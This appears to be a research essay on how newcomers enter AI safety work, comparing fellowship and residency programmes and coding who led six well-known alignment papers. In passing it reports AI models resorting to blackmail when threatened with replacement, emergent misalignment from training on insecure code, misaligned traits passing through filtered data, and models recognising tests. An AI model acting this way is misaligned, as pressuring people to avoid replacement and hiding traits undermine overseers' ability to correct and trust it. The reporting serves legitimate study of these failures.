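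Research judgement also may not carry over between fields. Buck Shlegeris, for example, overestimated how useful his mathematical skills would be in interpretability, and a professor of physics might make a similar mistake. The Residency partly protects against this because each resident works with an experienced mentor, but applications closed only in late November and there are no results yet.

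### The mentors' backgrounds

Anthropic gives a short description of the possible mentors for the Residency, who include:

| Mentor | Team they lead | Background given |
|---|---|---|
| Sara Price | Alignment Training | Data science |
| Ethan Perez | Alignment Science | Machine learning |
| Evan Hubinger | Alignment Stress-Testing | Formerly at MIRI |

Hubinger is a converted veteran, and Perez came from machine learning. Price is harder to classify, because data scientists often use machine learning and her description doesn't include what kind of work she did. The descriptions also omit when each person took up safety research, so they aren't enough to separate newcomers from veterans. But they show that a resident could learn safety research from a former theorist or a machine learning researcher.

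### Newcomers with neither background

A physicist who starts safety research through one of these programmes is a newcomer, but not one trained in machine learning. Counting everyone who isn't a veteran as an arrival from machine learning would therefore be a mistake.

The error could be large. Suppose newcomers make up 80% of the field, which is within the range estimated from the headcounts, and a quarter of them had no background in machine learning. The field would then be 60% newcomers with that background, 20% newcomers without it and 20% veterans, so there would be as many newcomers without it as veterans. The quarter is only an illustration, since no survey has measured the actual share.

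These newcomers are easy to miss because they soon acquire the experience they lacked. After four months as a fellow, a mathematician may have a machine learning paper and a job on a safety team, and would look ML-trained to anyone who found them through their publications. Classifying them correctly requires knowing what they did before they began safety research. Even then, some cases will be borderline, such as an engineer who took one deep learning course years earlier.

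Another new scheme draws on fields further from AI. According to Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, the company is recruiting researchers in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law. The fellowships last four months and pay between $100,000 and $167,000. Fellows will write tests and training tasks to measure and improve how well Claude reasons about their subjects. This is experimental work on a real model, but much of it is meant to make the model more capable, so the fellows may not count as alignment researchers. A philosopher who tests how Claude reasons about AI safety might, while a lawyer who teaches it to analyse contracts probably wouldn't.

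### The MATS Residency

MATS launched its own residency in August 2026, with up to 30 places a year. One of its three tracks, Bridge, is for experienced people from adjacent fields who need time to build a record in AI safety. MATS gives machine learning professors, policy researchers, senior industry researchers and academics on sabbatical as examples. The other two tracks are for researchers who want a two-year staff post and for people starting a new research agenda or organisation.

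Bridge overlaps only partly with Anthropic's programme. A machine learning professor who joined Bridge would be an ML-trained newcomer, but it is also open to MATS alumni who are already in the field and temporarily can't join a frontier AI company. Bridge applicants must have a research record, so Anthropic's programme would better suit a technical founder who has never done research. But MATS doesn't require a doctorate, a long publication list or previous work in AI safety, and it accepts confidential or unpublished work as evidence of ability. It also helps with visas.

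The table compares the four schemes. The pay figure for the MATS Residency comes from cleverhack, and the Fellows' annualized rate is their 2026 weekly stipend multiplied by 52.

| Programme | Length | Pay at an annual rate | How participants get a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | About $200,000 | Mentors pitch ideas, and fellows choose one and help shape it |
| Anthropic Residency | 6 weeks to 6 months | $350,000–$500,000 | Anthropic researchers outline problems and match residents to them |
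| Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship | 4 months | $300,000–$500,000 | Anthropic matches fellows to a defined project |
| MATS Residency | 6 to 24 months | $155,000–$285,000 | Applicants propose their own plan |

MATS planned to make its first offers in late December 2026, so neither residency has yet added anyone to the field.

### Mid-career professionals who struggled to get in

Thirteen people with an average of 15 years' professional experience told interviewers in 2026 that entering AI safety was the most complicated career change they had made. They came from technology, policy, operations, law, consulting and communications. One senior professional went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Others had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses and unpaid projects, and seven interviewees reached a point where they could no longer justify continuing.

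Several thought employers couldn't interpret experience gained elsewhere and looked for signs that a candidate already belonged to the AI safety community, such as the events they had attended or the vocabulary they used. Some people on the hiring side described screening questions of this kind. MATS selection data partly support this, since applicants' views on AI risk affected selection, but their previous involvement in safety programmes made little difference.

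Employers also have difficulty hiring. One organisation received 670 applications for one job, and another found that candidates with impressive operational experience did surprisingly badly in trials. The interviewers found most of their subjects through an earlier article about problems with hiring, which probably attracted people who had had a hard time. The interviewers didn't separate those who eventually got in from those still trying.

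Most of these people weren't trying to become empirical researchers, so their experience is only indirect evidence about how hard it is for, say, a physicist to enter alignment. The new residencies would remove some of the obstacles they described, especially the need to work unpaid. But an operations manager or communications specialist still couldn't join the Anthropic Residency, which is for technical leaders.

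### Does Anthropic decide what newcomers study?

A company that trains people entering the field can influence what the field works on. Anthropic has more influence than most, because it proposes the projects, pays the fellows and then hires over a third of them. Its Fellows Program covers a wide range of experimental topics, including interpretability, scalable oversight, security and the welfare of AI systems, but not agent foundations. A fellow would also struggle to study whether companies like Anthropic should be building frontier models at all, because the programme consists of experiments aligned with the company's priorities.

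Anthropic doesn't directly address this concern in its announcements, but some features of the programme reduce it. Fellows choose between projects and help design the one they pick. Anthropic expects them to publish, so outsiders can check the results. It says fellows mainly use open models and publicly available services, which they could keep using after leaving. It also says many fellows have gone on to safety work at other organisations.

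Fellows have also published results that don't flatter Anthropic. In one project, they put 16 leading models, including Anthropic's own, in simulated companies where the models could read sensitive information and send emails. Some models resorted to blackmail when threatened with replacement or given conflicting goals. Another project produced a finding that is awkward for any company that trains new models on the output of old ones. Fellows made a model love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way, even after the researchers filtered the data, provided both models had started from the same base model.

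The concern is more serious for the Residency. Anthropic wants residents for their judgement about which problems are worth studying, but has its own researchers outline the problems. This is sensible for a six-week placement, since someone new to machine learning could easily waste it all on a badly chosen project, but a professor who stays for six months might reasonably expect to propose a project. Anthropic responds that residents should finish ready to continue "whether at Anthropic or elsewhere", but its programme doesn't pay for the independent work that might follow.

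The MATS Residency gives people more freedom and more time. MATS promises that residents will keep ownership of their ideas and says its list of preferred subjects, such as the safe automation of alignment research, isn't meant to limit what they propose. It still chooses between proposals, partly by how much it thinks each could reduce catastrophic risk, so applicants have a reason to write what they expect MATS to like. But they can propose a question that no AI company has asked and spend up to two years on it.

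## Who led and supervised six well-known papers

Anthropic and MATS can influence which topics newcomers study, but someone in each project still has to choose the question. Headcounts can't identify that person, though author lists help somewhat. In machine learning, the first author usually did most of the work and the last usually supervised it. If newcomers mostly run experiments while veterans supervise them, newcomers should tend to be listed first and veterans last.

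Six well-known papers published between 2022 and 2026 provide a rough test of this hypothesis. Two clearly fit it, one clearly doesn't, and three are ambiguous, partly because it is hard to establish when some of their authors began safety research.

### What the six papers found

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT. The team hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank a model's outputs. They trained GPT-3 to imitate the examples, then rewarded it for answers that a second model predicted the contractors would rank highly. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. On tasks that required sticking to a given text, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%).

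In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic had language models write the questions for testing other language models. They found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a weak supervisor can train a much stronger model, as people may one day have to do. They had a model about as capable as GPT-2 label training examples for GPT-4, and then measured how much of the gap between the two models GPT-4 recovered:

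gap recovered = (GPT-4's score with weak labels − weak model's score) / (GPT-4's score with correct labels − weak model's score)

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap, and nearly 80% when the researchers encouraged it to make confident predictions. It recovered much less of the gap when predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer.

The two papers from 2025 are Owain Evans's collaborations. In *Emergent Misalignment*, training a model on insecure code made it misbehave in unrelated ways. In *Subliminal Learning*, a model picked up another model's traits, such as a preference for owls, from sequences of numbers.

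Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents try to reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, testing them and sharing the results. Their best methods reduced all ten failures. Twenty-eight human researchers had tackled seven of these, and the agents beat the best human idea on each one. The comparison favoured the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

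### Coding one paper, step by step

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* shows how much judgement it can take to identify a paper's first and senior authors, which is the first step in the coding. Collin Burns is the first of twelve authors. Jeff Wu is listed last, the usual place for the senior author, but probably only because the last seven names, from Aschenbrenner to Wu, are in alphabetical order. The paper also marks ten people, including Wu, as primary authors. The other two, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, led the Superalignment team, according to AXRP, and therefore count as the senior authors.

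Leike was running alignment experiments before mid-2020, so he is a continuing veteran. Sutskever took up alignment later and is a newcomer. Burns is borderline. He co-wrote *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* with Dan Hendrycks, Jacob Steinhardt and others. It came out in August 2020, and he had probably begun work on it before GPT-3 appeared. If he did so to make AI safer, he is a continuing veteran by a matter of weeks or months.

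Burns studied machine learning as a doctoral student at Berkeley, and the papers listed on his website include two that introduced tests of models' mathematical ability and general knowledge. Leike did his doctorate under the machine learning researcher Marcus Hutter, according to 80,000 Hours, and then went to the Future of Humanity Institute and DeepMind. Sutskever was already at OpenAI when he moved into alignment research.

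The table codes all six papers in the same way. "Unknown" means that the person's own pages and public profiles don't settle the point.

| Paper | Author and position | Status | Training | Route into safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Long Ouyang, first | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| | Ryan Lowe, last and team lead | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| | Jan Leike, team lead | Continuing veteran | Machine learning | Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind |
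| Model-Written Evaluations | Ethan Perez, first | Borderline | Machine learning | Internship at Mila, then a PhD |
| | Jared Kaplan, last | Unknown | Physics, then machine learning | OpenAI or Anthropic |
| Weak-to-Strong Generalization | Collin Burns, first | Borderline | Machine learning | University research |
| | Jan Leike, team lead | Continuing veteran | As above | As above |
| | Ilya Sutskever, team lead | Newcomer | Machine learning | Move within OpenAI |
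| Emergent Misalignment | Jan Betley, first | Newcomer | Software development | ARENA and the Astra Fellowship |
| | Owain Evans, last | Continuing veteran | Philosophy, then machine learning | Future of Humanity Institute |
| Subliminal Learning | Alex Cloud, first | Newcomer | Statistics and machine learning | Unknown |
| | Owain Evans, last | Continuing veteran | As above | As above |
| Automated Researchers | Chen Yueh-Han, first | Probably a newcomer | Graduate research, subject unknown | Unknown before the Anthropic Fellows Program |
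| | Jan Kirchner, last | Newcomer | Computational neuroscience | Mentoring from Evans |

Some of these entries rest on little evidence. Long Ouyang's publication list goes back to 2012 and includes a 2020 paper on using human feedback to train models to summarise text. It is unclear whether he began that project before or after GPT-3 came out, or why he joined it.

Perez could easily be a veteran. According to 80,000 Hours' *Ethan Perez*, he became interested in AI safety before his PhD, and proposals for debate between AI systems inspired him to take an internship at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. He then did a doctorate in language processing at New York University, according to FAR.AI's *Ethan Perez* page. His LessWrong profile lists experiments on debate among his past work. If he ran any of them before mid-2020, he was already a veteran when he became first author, and the hypothesis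 doesn't predict a veteran in that position.

Kaplan left physics and helped build GPT-3, according to the Hertz Foundation, but it isn't clear when he took up safety research.

The entries for Betley and Cloud are more certain. Betley was a software developer for over a decade and moved to AI safety in 2023, according to MATS's *Jan Betley*. Cloud has a doctorate in statistics and worked on reinforcement learning at Riot Games and Amazon, according to MATS's *Alex Cloud*. He was still publishing on game-playing algorithms in 2023, so he is unlikely to have been a safety researcher before GPT-3. Chen was a graduate student researcher at New York University in 2025, so he probably wasn't one either.

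### Do newcomers experiment while veterans supervise?

Only *Emergent Misalignment* and *Subliminal Learning* clearly have a newcomer as first author and a veteran as last author. If author order were unrelated to date of entry, two papers that each paired a newcomer with a veteran would still both list the veteran last one time in four. The veteran is also the same person in both papers, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

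Newcomers would often be first authors anyway, because they probably make up at least three quarters of the field. Fellowships make this more likely. In the stream that Anthropic's mentors share at MATS, projects usually lead to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author, and Anthropic has had the same aim for its own fellows.

The senior positions are more informative. Leike or Evans helped lead four of the six papers, a large share given that veterans probably make up no more than a quarter of the field. But veterans may have supervised simply because almost nobody else had enough experience. Senior people in any profession tend to have been there longer, and in early 2022 newcomers had worked in the field for less than two years, so few had had time to build a team.

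None of the twelve people in the table is a known converted veteran, although five cases are unclear or borderline. This isn't surprising if converts are only a few per cent of the field. A different choice of papers would have included one, such as Evan Hubinger, the last author of *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, whose co-authors include Perez and Buck Shlegeris.

### Where the questions came from

Veterans influenced some of the six papers more than the author order suggests. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues call their work a direct application of human feedback to language models, a method that goes back to the 2017 experiment by Paul Christiano, Leike and others. Christiano had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to AXRP (2021), and had left for the Alignment Research Center by the time the paper came out. He is third from last in a list of twenty authors,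 although he had done as much as anyone to establish the approach. Veterans had chosen much of the project's direction before it started, whatever Ouyang's and Lowe's backgrounds turn out to be.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also took its central question from the older literature. Burns and colleagues write that earlier researchers, including Christiano, Hubinger and the agent foundations theorists Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, had addressed the problem of superhuman systems mainly through theory and toy problems. The paper added an experiment that anyone with a weak model and a strong one could run. Burns may have played a large part in that. As a doctoral student he had worked on the closely related problem of finding out what a language model knows without relying on human labels. He also thanks Christiano, Hendrycks and Steinhardt for "many formative discussions over the years".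 It's hard to tell from this whether the idea came from the people who led the team or from someone they hired.

In the 2026 paper, AI agents chose most of the methods. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from ideas written by experienced researchers and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups of runs reached similar scores. People still decided which ten failures to work on and which tests to use. The researchers counted as experienced had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, so they had entered the field around the start of 2024 on average.

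### Newcomers who became supervisors

Jan Kirchner, who had no background in mainstream machine learning, is the clearest counterexample in the six papers. His profile on a forum where he posts as Jan describes him as a doctoral student in computational neuroscience at a Max Planck institute, and Foresight Institute's *Jan Kirchner* mentions research on the developing visual cortex. Evans mentored him in 2022. A year later he was at OpenAI, as one of ten primary authors on *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. By 2026 he was at Anthropic and was last author, apparently as a mentor, on a paper whose first author was an Anthropic fellow.

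Sutskever is a different kind of exception because he had been a senior machine learning researcher for years and could lead an alignment team as soon as he changed subject. His case is therefore weak evidence that someone who enters the field in a junior role can rise quickly.

Cloud would count as both an experimenter and a supervisor, since he was listed first on some papers and near the end on others at about the same time. In 2025 he was first author of *Subliminal Learning*, with Evans as last author. ML Anthology's *Cloud, Alex* page also lists him second to last, just before Alex Turner, on a 2025 paper about making models unlearn things and on another from 2026. Cloud and Turner mentor a MATS team together, and Betley now mentors at MATS too.

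Evans has had a large influence on this small set of people. He lists 39 mentees on his website, 27 of them from 2021 or later, including Betley, Cloud and Kirchner. David Krueger and Richard Ngo are among the earlier ones. His case supports a weaker version of the hypothesis, that veterans trained some of the newcomers who now train others.

### Neel Nanda

Neel Nanda isn't the first or senior author of any of the six papers, but he is probably the best-known newcomer to become a supervisor. He writes in *About Me* that he finished a mathematics degree at Cambridge in 2020, after internships at two trading firms. He then spent a year learning about AI safety through internships at the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and CHAI. That makes him a newcomer from outside machine learning. He next studied language models at Anthropic under Chris Olah, who had published interpretability research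 before GPT-3. After that he worked independently, then joined Google DeepMind.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he recalls that he joined DeepMind as an individual researcher and took over the interpretability team more or less "by accident" when its head stepped down a few months later. At the time of the interview, he was 26 and had no doctorate. He had mentored about 50 people in four years, seven of whom were working at frontier AI companies.

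Nanda attributes his rise mostly to luck. Mechanistic interpretability was tiny and growing fast when he took it up, and he thinks people who join such a field can quickly become some of its most experienced researchers, for reasons only loosely related to their ability. He also enjoys supervising, which he says many researchers do only grudgingly. His point about timing is plausible and probably applies to other subjects that barely existed in 2020 and so had few veterans to supervise newcomers.

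Nanda, a newcomer, also leads a team at one of the largest AI companies and has changed its research direction. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained why the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. It now prefers problems where researchers can check their progress on current models. One of his examples was an Anthropic study of whether a Claude model could recognise when it was being tested, in which a simple technique worked better than complex ones.

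### What a larger study would need

Six papers can't settle the question, especially since they were chosen for being well known, not at random. OpenAI or Anthropic employees wrote three of them, and Anthropic's fellows worked on two more. None comes from an ordinary university group, where the last author is often a professor. A professor who took up safety after GPT-3 may be a newcomer supervising newcomers, so a more representative sample might contain more counterexamples.

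Author order is also an imperfect sign of influence, partly because some papers, such as *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, list names alphabetically. A last author may have chosen the question and met the team every week, or only secured funding and read a draft.

A better study would draw, say, 50 empirical alignment papers at random from each year between 2021 and 2026, with fixed shares from companies, universities and nonprofits. The researchers would ask each paper's team who first proposed the question, who ran the experiments, who supervised, and when and why each of those people began safety research. Two people would code the answers independently.

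The most useful papers would be those with a newcomer in one role and a veteran in the other. If date of entry made no difference, newcomers would supervise veterans about as often as the reverse. If 30% of the 300 papers were of this kind, the study could estimate how often the veteran was the supervisor to within about ten percentage points.

It would still need to separate date of entry from experience, since in any given year every veteran has been in the field longer than every newcomer. One way is to compare people with equal experience in different years, such as 2016 entrants in 2021 and 2021 entrants in 2026, when each group had five years in the field. If both groups were equally likely to be supervising by then, time in the field is what matters, and arriving before GPT-3 is no advantage in itself.

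The questionnaire should also cover AI agents, because the agents in the 2026 paper proposed 1,601 methods but are not listed as authors.
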